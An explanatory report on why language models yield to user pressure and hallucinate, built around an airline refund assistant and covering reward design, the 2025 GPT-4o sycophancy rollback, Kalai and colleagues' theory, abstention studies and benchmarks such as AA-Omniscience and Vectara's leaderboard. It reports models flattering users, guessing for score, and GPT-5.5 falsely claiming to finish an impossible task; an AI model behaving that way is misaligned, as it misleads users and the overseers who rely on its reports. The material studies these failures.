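How the user presents a falsehood affects how often a model accepts it. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text, and presented the same wrong answers in five ways. In single-turn tests, models adopted the wrong answer 58% of the time on average when the user simply stated it, 45% when the user appealed to authority, and 40% when the user appealed to social consensus. Presenting the answer as the user's own belief or firm conviction was less effective. Under repeated pressure, the bare statement still worked best, but appeals to consensus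 worked better than appeals to authority.

The gap of 18 points between a bare statement and an appeal to consensus is substantial, although the paper concludes that the framing of pressure matters less than its presence. The gap may arise because "I believe" marks a claim as an opinion, while a plain statement looks like information. If so, a passenger who misremembers the refund rule may be more likely to mislead the assistant than one who argues with it.

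In medicine, the falsehood might be an invented test result in a patient's notes. A 2025 study by Omar and others in *Communications Medicine* describes models as highly vulnerable to attacks with fabricated clinical details. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes the study as unrealistic because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. This is a fair objection to using the results to estimate everyday error rates. But a clerk who copies a result into the wrong patient's file creates much the same input by accident, so the weakness matters even without an attack.

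A good test should also check that a model accepts true information. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* describes such a test, with 500 invented hospital cases. For each case, the model receives an authentic excerpt from a clinical guideline and an altered one, and must choose the more trustworthy one. A model that accepts or rejects everything it reads has no basis for choosing correctly.

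### How training can reward giving way

Developers can make a model sycophantic by training it on people's approval. In reinforcement learning, a response's score usually combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct and whether users like it. These signals conflict when users dislike the correct answer.

Suppose a correct refusal scores 1 for accuracy, but only 30% of passengers give it a thumbs-up. A false promise of a refund scores 0 for accuracy and gets a thumbs-up from 80%. If accuracy has a weight of $w$ and approval has the remaining weight, the refusal scores higher only if

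$$w + 0.3(1-w) > 0.8(1-w),$$

which means that $w$ must be more than one third. With a lower weight on accuracy, training would favour the false promise, even though nobody asked for a model that lies.

Rewarding a model for user approval probably contributed to a failure in GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in April 2025. An update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

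OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Their approval was weak reassurance, because a test of whether users like a model tends to favor one trained to win approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead. It later promised to add one and to consider blocking releases over behavior problems.

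The incident mostly concerned flattery and emotional validation, so it doesn't show how often the model abandoned correct facts. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* suggests that these may be separate problems, and that fixing one may not help with the others. It also finds that sycophancy and useful updating depend on partly overlapping components of a model. Training that suppresses sycophancy may therefore damage useful updating, and training a model simply to repeat its answers would carry a similar risk.

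*Pressure, What Pressure?* tries to avoid this by using separate rewards for resisting pressure and for responding to evidence. An airline that can't retrain its model could do something similar in software. Whenever a passenger objects, the assistant could look up the refund rule again and change its answer only if the rule or the facts of the booking support the change.

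## Why language models hallucinate

A language model can invent a refund deadline even when the passenger has asked a fair question and hasn't argued with it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains such errors in two steps. Pretraining produces errors wherever facts follow no pattern, and the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. *Nature* published a version of the paper in April 2026 under a title that stresses the second step, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

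The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. Yet large models hardly ever make spelling mistakes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, uses pet photos to explain the difference. Given enough labelled photos, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to work out a pet's birthday from its photo, because there is no pattern to learn.

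### Sorting valid statements from errors

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing text generation with a task they call Is-It-Valid, in which a program labels statements as valid or as errors. Half of the statements come from the training text, which the researchers assume is free of errors. The other half are plausible errors picked at random.

Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The sorter accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, and otherwise rejects it. A model that sorts badly must then also generate errors:

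$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta.$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the sorting task that the model gets wrong.
- $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of plausible errors. The sorter's threshold is $1/|\mathcal{E}|$.
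- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

The factor of two comes from the two ways the sorter can go wrong. One is to accept an error. Errors make up half of the sorting task and are all equally common, so each accounts for $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of it. But the sorter accepts an error only if the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, twice that share. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

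The sorter can also reject a valid statement. Suppose the valid statements it rejects make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the sorting task. A well-calibrated model gives about 30% of its own probability to statements below the threshold. Little of that 30% can go to valid statements, because there are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, for a total of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest must go to errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound, and $\delta$ allows for a model whose share below the threshold isn't quite 30%.

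The bound can be very close to the true error rate. For example, suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text and a model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects them all, including the right one. It gets the valid half of the task wrong, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half. With one valid answer, 364 errors and a $\delta$ of zero, the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

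A large $\delta$ would make the bound useless, but $\delta$ is likely to be small after pretraining. If a model gave the statements it accepts too much probability overall, scaling their probabilities down by the same factor would improve its predictions of the training text, which is the aim of pretraining. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be close to 1 if the training text mostly gives answers. It would also predict that text very badly, so pretraining doesn't lead to such a model.

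### Birthdays that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often a base model, one that has only been pretrained, will get arbitrary facts wrong. The estimate depends on the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose subject appears just once. If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, a base model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

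Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. Of these, 800 are about a few celebrities who appear many times, and 200 are about people who appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that its subject appears nowhere else. So the next statement we collect from the same sources also has roughly a 20% chance of being about somebody new. This reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample had missed.

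The training text has no information about the date for a person it doesn't mention. A calibrated base model still gives a date as often as the training text would, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so its error rate is about 20%.

In the proof, a model may memorise every birthday in its training text, including the singletons, and still make errors about people who never appeared. The singletons only indicate how many such people there are, so the result does not mean that models get a fact wrong if they have seen it only once. The 20% is also a share of questions, weighted by how often people ask them, and not a share of people. In the example, the 200 singletons account for a fifth of the statements but may be nearly all of the people in the data.

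The full theorem has correction terms that the 20% figure omits. For birthdays, with $N$ training statements and a singleton rate of $\text{sr}$, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

For a perfectly calibrated model, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with 100 million statements, but this guaranteed minimum drops below 8% with one million. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate would be at most 20.1% with 100 million statements. For large amounts of text, the lowest error rate a calibrated base model can achieve on such facts is therefore close to the singleton rate.

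### What the birthday result assumes

The birthday result assumes that every possible answer is equally likely and that no fact helps to predict another. Refund deadlines are more predictable. If most airlines allowed 30 days, a model that guessed 30 for an unfamiliar partner airline would often be right, and its error rate would be lower than the birthday result suggests.

The proofs also assume that the training text is entirely true, states each fact in only one way and contains the same mix of questions that users later ask. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors, not fewer, when these assumptions fail, because models also repeat misconceptions from their training text and receive questions unlike any in it. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes his work with Kalai as "entirely theoretical". The proofs are sound, but they don't measure how much of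 the hallucination in a commercial assistant comes from rare facts.

Some errors have little to do with missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" across ten attempts, although the question contains everything needed to answer it. They classify this as an error caused by a poor model. The model reads the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and reached the correct answer of 1.

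### Why guessing survives post-training

The airline's passengers use a model that has been through post-training, which could in principle teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages abstaining. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 1-in-365 chance of guessing a birthday correctly therefore has an expected score of 1/365 if it guesses and zero if it abstains. However unsure the model is, it can never score higher by abstaining than by guessing.

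In a check of ten popular benchmarks, nine scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, used a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might score lower than a fair response with invented details.

Searching for documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If the airline's assistant searches the policy pages and finds nothing about partner flights, guessing still has a higher expected score than admitting it found nothing.

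Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold $t$, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, while a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. A model that has a probability $c$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $c$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, which is a slip). Answering at 60% confidence has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence the expected score is $+0.2$, so it should answer. A threshold of 90% raises the penalty to 9 points.

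India's JEE engineering entrance exam, earlier versions of the American SAT and hallucination researchers have all used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to the main benchmarks, such as the coding test SWE-bench, because a few separate hallucination tests have little influence next to hundreds of tests that reward guessing. They also want each question to state the confidence threshold above which a model should answer. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often does best when the penalty is large, and one that answers more often does best when it is small. Stating the threshold lets one model adapt to every threshold and lets testers check whether it abstains more as the threshold rises.

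OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini above the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. But for every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more and got only two more right. With a penalty of one point per error, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, would have scored slightly higher by abstaining from every question. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because neither model had been told of a penalty.

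The table supports the claim that accuracy alone is a misleading score. It is weaker evidence that benchmarks cause hallucination, because the two models differ in much more than how often they abstain. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". It also released a model that abstains on half the questions and scores slightly lower on accuracy, so leaderboards can't be the only influence on how developers train. A developer can reward abstention in its own training regardless of how public benchmarks score it. The incentive argument explains why a developer might not do so, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

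### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers go further and claim that hallucination is mathematically unavoidable. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) offer several proofs in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. One uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models as $h_0, h_1, h_2$ and so on, and all possible questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on. They then define the truth so that the right answer to $s_0$ differs from $h_0$'s answer, the right answer to $s_1$ differs from $h_1$'s, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

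The argument is valid, but it has little bearing on refund rules. It shows that for any list of models, somebody can define a set of "facts" on which every model on the list fails. The airline's policy doesn't depend on any model's output, so a model could get every fact about it right without contradicting the theorem.

Mohsin and colleagues add that each model fails on infinitely many questions, but their proof has a mistake. It assigns question number $k$ to model number $k \bmod (k+1)$, the remainder after dividing $k$ by $k+1$. This is always $k$ itself, so each model gets only one question. A list that returns to every model infinitely often would fix the proof, so the mistake doesn't affect the dispute.

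The second proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. A language model is a program, so if it answers every such question with yes or no, it will be wrong on infinitely many of them. The halting problem is closer to questions that people really ask, such as whether a loop in their code will ever end.

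A third argument is that a model of finite size can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, so it has to compress them and will lose some.

Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can abstain. They describe a system that uses a calculator and a database of fixed questions, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, though few people would want to use it. The same reply works for the halting problem. A program could run the user's code for a minute, answer "yes, it stops" if the code stops, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It would never be wrong, despite Turing's theorem. Mohsin and colleagues rule this out by requiring the model to answer yes or no, and they count a refusal as a different failure, incompleteness.

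The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what to count as a failure. No model can answer every question correctly, but a model can avoid ever stating a falsehood if it leaves enough questions unanswered. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement, and "I don't know" is neither, so the reply seems right and "inevitable" seems too strong. The bound from the sorting task is consistent with this. It applies to calibrated models, and a model that makes no errors on unfamiliar facts has to depart from the statistics of its training text.

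To abstain, a model still has to identify the questions it can't answer. OpenAI suggests that this can be easier than answering them, and gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no ability in Māori can abstain, while a model with some ability has to estimate how reliable its answer is. The airline's assistant is more like the second model. It has learned from many refund rules, so it can easily invent a deadline for partner flights.

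### Accuracy against range

Avoiding false output also limits the range of valid output a model can produce. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and others on models that learn a language from examples. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce some valid output. At the extremes, a model could repeat only sentences from its training text, which are all valid if the text is, or produce every valid sentence along with many invalid ones.

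For example, an airline could limit its assistant to 50 approved replies, none of them false, but a passenger with an unusual case would get no help. An assistant that writes its own replies could help her, but it might also give her a wrong answer. The airline can choose a point between these extremes by letting the assistant abstain when it is unsure. How often it should abstain depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A wrong refund deadline might cost a few hundred dollars, as it did in Air Canada's case, while an unnecessary "I don't know" means a phone call to an agent.

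### How models choose between answering and abstaining

Recent experiments suggest that models can abstain selectively when they have the option. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined which questions GPT-4o chose to answer. The model's calibrated confidence predicted this choice, with about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily the answer could be retrieved. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%. Under the penalty scheme, that threshold corresponds to a penalty of about 3.3 points per error, so GPT-4o was much more cautious than a model that had learned always to guess.

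Smaller open models are less reliable. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights on a mix of ordinary questions, questions that have no answer, and questions whose answer is missing from the supplied text. Just before a model produced its first token, the study compared the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer with that of the most likely token that would begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". The higher-scoring option matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

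On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a small Gemma model. Yet the gap between the two scores still helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, the answerable question had the larger gap about 81% of the time. The models therefore fail partly because they don't make good use of information they already contain.

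To find the cause, Nguyen and colleagues strengthened or weakened parts of each network and measured the effect on the two scores. The decision to answer or abstain depended mainly on a small share of the parts, typically about 5%. Parts that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining in later ones, where they are often too weak to reverse the tendency to answer.

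Strengthening the parts that favor abstaining, by up to three times, made the models answer about a third fewer unanswerable questions. But they also abstained on 42% of answerable questions, up from 32%, so they became more cautious but not much better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A small separate program that read the signals from these parts chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more than the models themselves, and cut wrongful abstentions to 13%.

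This method needs access to the network's internal values, which an airline that rents its model doesn't have. It also covers only questions that have no answer. A person's birthday has a correct answer even if it wasn't in the model's training data, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the same parts of the network control such errors.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, studied questions that have answers and changed only the prompt. They asked the model to state its confidence, gave it principles about honesty, and told it that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1 and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. Whenever the model abstained, they made it guess, which showed whether it had been right to abstain. The table gives their results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts.

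| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered | Would-be errors withheld | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions about abstaining | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| Answers filtered by stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |

Without instructions, GPT-5 mini guessed on almost every question, as Kalai's account would predict. Simply inviting the model to say "I don't know" removed most of its errors but also more than half of its correct answers. Given the same invitation, a small Llama model answered only 0.2% of the questions. I-CALM lost fewer correct answers, though for GPT-5 mini a simple filter on stated confidence did slightly better. Averaged over three models, I-CALM separated right from wrong answers 28.7% better than the strongest alternative that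 answered as many questions.

Zong and colleagues treat the plain invitation as causing excessive abstention, but under their own payoffs GPT-5 mini would have scored higher with it than with I-CALM. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 70%. With I-CALM, only about 64% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right. Its average score works out at 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by always abstaining and the 0.45 it would have scored with the plain invitation. The announced payoffs made GPT-5 mini more careful, but did not make it follow the 70% threshold. An airline that puts such payoffs in its assistant's instructions would therefore need to measure how often the answers are right, and raise the reward for abstaining if too many are wrong.

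## How hallucination rates are measured and why they disagree

In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% on a test called AA-Omniscience and 9.3% on a leaderboard run by the software company Vectara. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. AA-Omniscience asks hard questions that the model must answer from memory. When the model didn't give a right answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time rather than, for example, declining to answer. Vectara's 9.3% is the share of the model's summaries that contained something the original article didn't support. An airline would most want to know how often an assistant misinforms passengers who ask everyday questions, which neither figure measures.

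### False answers from memory

AA-Omniscience, run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, consists of short factual questions that a model must answer without documents or a search tool. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models.

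The instructions tell each model to give just the answer or to make clear that it doesn't know, which they describe as "better" than a wrong answer. Another model then grades the response. For a question about the heat content of coal coke, the correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is graded as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted.

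If a model gives $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers and abstains $a$ times, the three main measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model did not get right. To find the share of all questions that it answered wrongly, we multiply the rate by the share that it did not get right.

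Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, the highest at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate is a share of the 43% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. Subtracting 37 from 57 gives a net score of 20, which matches the score in *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*. Of the definite answers the model gave, about 39% were wrong, which is bad but far below 86%.

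The same arithmetic works backwards for two rival models, whose accuracy follows from their hallucination rates and net scores.

| Model, spring 2026 | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |

GPT-5.5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Gemini but gave about 15 more wrong answers per hundred questions, because it hardly ever declined to answer. As Kalai and colleagues argue, a test that counts only correct answers rewards this behavior.

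### Why three models lead on three measures

Artificial Analysis has since replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 that it had published, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so the results are not comparable with those from the spring.

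On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed a different leader for each measure. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score (54), Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%). Argon was not among the top three on net score, so it scored no more than 46. Given its 4% hallucination rate, that means it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

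| Model, November 2026 | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48% | 2–4% | at least 50% | 4% | at most 46 |

The three models differ in their factual knowledge and in the confidence threshold at which they answer. Fable 5.1 answers about nine questions in ten, so it gives the most correct answers but also many wrong ones. Argon gives a full answer to about half at most, and those answers are nearly always right. Carbon has the highest net score because it abstains on most of the questions it would get wrong and still answers well over half correctly.

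Carbon's lead also depends on the penalty for an error. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, but Jackson and colleagues suggest half a point as an alternative, which would give Fable 5.1 a score of 57 and Carbon 56. With a penalty of three points, which suits a user who wants answers only when the model is at least 75% sure, Carbon would score 45 and Fable 5.1 would score 2. An airline that loses money each time a model gives a wrong refund deadline should choose a penalty that matches its costs before it looks at the ranking.

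The hallucination rate is the hardest of the three measures to interpret, because it can rise when a model learns more. Suppose two assistants each answer 20 of 100 questions wrongly. If one gets 40 right, its rate is 20 out of the 60 it didn't get right, or 33%. If the other gets 70 right, its rate is 20 out of 30, or 67%, even though both gave the same number of wrong answers. Something similar happened with real models. When the test began in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 64%, so it answered about 39% of the questions wrongly. Fable 5.1 has a higher rate but gives a little over half as many wrong answers, on a harder set of questions.

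A model can also get a very low hallucination rate by rarely answering. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. The model has only about a billion weights, too few to store many expert facts, but it abstained or gave a partial answer on 99% of the questions it didn't get right. A model that attempted three questions out of 100 and got two right would also have a rate of about 1%, because it would have made one error on the 98 questions it didn't get right.

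A model that never answered would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. That net score would have ranked it fourth of 36 models when the test launched. Jackson and colleagues considered this a minor problem because every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. But Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%, so a model that never answered would still get a third of the marks available for the test.

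### What AA-Omniscience leaves out

GPT-5.5's 37% comes from questions that are hard by design, so it is not an estimate of how often the model is wrong in general. Easier questions would produce fewer errors. The questions are also all in English, and many of the sources come from the United States or Britain. GPT-5 wrote the questions, so their style may suit OpenAI's models slightly better than others.

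Some of the grading choices are also debatable. In one of the grader's examples from 2025, a model answers that it doesn't know who invented a philosophical thought experiment but that it could have been either of two people. The grader should count this as no attempt, so a hedged guess isn't penalized. Other examples contradict each other. The grader should accept "100.2 million" when the answer is 100 million, but should mark "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the answer is 28 million. Such cases are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but they could matter when two models are a point apart.

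### Claims that a document doesn't support

Most companies give their assistants documents to read and need to know whether those documents support the answers. Vectara tests this by having models summarise articles from a private collection. A separate program, trained to judge whether one text supports another, compares each summary with its article. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that the program judges unsupported.

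Models that do badly when answering from memory can do well on Vectara's summarising test. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026*, a second-hand source, lists Vectara's results from May 2026 as 9.3% for GPT-5.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. This order is the reverse of their order on AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate. The three rates are close enough that the order may not mean much, but the caution that helped Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience gave it no advantage in summarising.

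One reason the rates disagree is that being supported by a source and being true are different standards. Suppose the airline's policy page is out of date and still allows late claims. If an assistant repeats the page, it tells the passenger something false, but Vectara's test would count the answer as supported. If the assistant instead gives the current rule from memory, its answer is correct, but the test would count it as a hallucination.

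The choice of documents also has a large effect on the measured rate. Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source software, keeps a copy of Vectara's table from August 2025, when the company used an older set of articles. The best model in that table had a rate of 0.6%, and several others were below 1%. Vectara later switched to a set meant to be difficult for the strongest models. Rates of around 10% on the new set don't mean models have become worse at summarising.

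That table also shows how often each model produced a summary and how long the summaries were. Moonshot's Kimi K2 summarised only 89.5% of the articles, so its hallucination rate of 1.1% leaves out about a tenth of them. Length matters because one unsupported claim makes the whole summary count as a failure. If each sentence had a 1% chance of containing such a claim, a five-sentence summary would fail about 5% of the time and a ten-sentence one about 10%.

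Measured hallucination rates can also be wrong because the grader is a model that can misjudge a summary. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), from Vectara, acknowledges the limitations of existing detectors and introduces a judge that receives examples of hallucinations labelled by people. It applies this judge to question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries.

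A document can also lack the answer, as the airline's documents do for partner flights. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested this in August 2026 with 204 questions about figures missing from the long documents supplied. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, only 81.4%. The model that nearly always guessed when answering from memory hardly ever did so when given a document. Perhaps a model can more easily detect that a figure is missing from a document than from its own memory.

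HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* scored 37 Chinese and American models separately on factual hallucination, which contradicts reality, and faithful hallucination, which departs from the context. According to the school's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, the models were generally better at staying faithful to the context than at getting facts right. The lowest-ranked model, Spark 4.0 Ultra, scored 19 for facts and 64 for faithfulness, and the four models ranked just above it had lower faithfulness scores.

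### Errors in ordinary use

Estimating how often an assistant misleads people in practice requires the questions people really ask, which developers have but rarely share. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic and allowed the models to browse the web. A grading model, also with web access, picked out the factual claims in each response and checked them.

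For the reasoning version of GPT-5, 4.5% of claims were false and 4.8% of responses contained at least one major error, compared with 12.7% and 22.0% for the older model o3. Both measures are reasonable, but the share of responses is more useful to someone who relies on whole answers, because an answer with more claims, such as a longer summary, is more likely to contain an error.

These figures describe models from 2025, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test on the same conversations. People who checked the grader agreed with it on only about 75% of claims, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between the two models is large enough that it probably reflects a real improvement.

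Tests based on professional work are a partial substitute for private conversations. Artificial Analysis runs one with 120 legal tasks from the company Harvey, in which a model reads case documents and writes memos or other legal papers. A panel of three models grades the work and gives a task zero if the work contains any material hallucination. This rule reflects how a law firm might react to a memo that cites an invented clause. But the zeros are part of an overall pass rate, so a low score could also come from accurate but incomplete work.

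None of these tests measures whether a model tells the truth about its own work. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, gave models an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. For an airline, the equivalent would be an assistant that tells a passenger it has filed her claim when it hasn't.

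### Detecting invention from varying answers

All the tests so far need a correct answer or a source document to compare with. An airline can't look up every reply while a passenger waits, so it would be useful to detect made-up answers from the model's behaviour alone. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this, based on the idea that a model that makes up an answer will often make up a different one the next time it is asked the same question.

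Their method samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which another language model can judge. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k.$$

This is the share-based version of the measure. A fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. The formula is nearly the same as the one Errica and colleagues use for prompt sensitivity, but here the wording of the question stays fixed.

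Suppose the airline asks its assistant ten times how long passengers have to claim a refund for a partner flight. Four answers say 60 days, three say 30, two say 90 and one says that passengers must claim before departure. The entropy is

$$H = -(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.28.$$

Now suppose the airline asks ten times about its own flights, and the assistant says no in ten different wordings. All ten answers fall into one group, so the entropy is 0. Comparing the texts word for word would have produced ten groups and an entropy of $\ln 10$, or 2.30, the highest possible with ten samples. Grouping by meaning stops harmless variation in wording from looking like uncertainty. The airline could set a threshold, for example 0.5, above which the assistant abstains or hands over to a person. A nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.33, so the assistant would still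 answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It scored 0.79 on average at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Entropy calculated without regard to meaning scored 0.69. The improvement is useful, but a detector that scores 0.79 still misses many errors or raises many false alarms.

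Some false alarms come from questions with more than one correct answer. If a passenger asks how to contact the airline, the assistant might suggest the phone, the website or the airport desk in different answers, and the entropy would be high although nothing is wrong. The method also takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer, plus the comparisons between answers. It can't work at temperature zero, where the only variation comes from rounding.

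### Errors that a model repeats

If the assistant says "60 days" all ten times, the semantic entropy is 0 whether or not the deadline exists. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They aim to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, not errors that a model learned from false training text or makes systematically.

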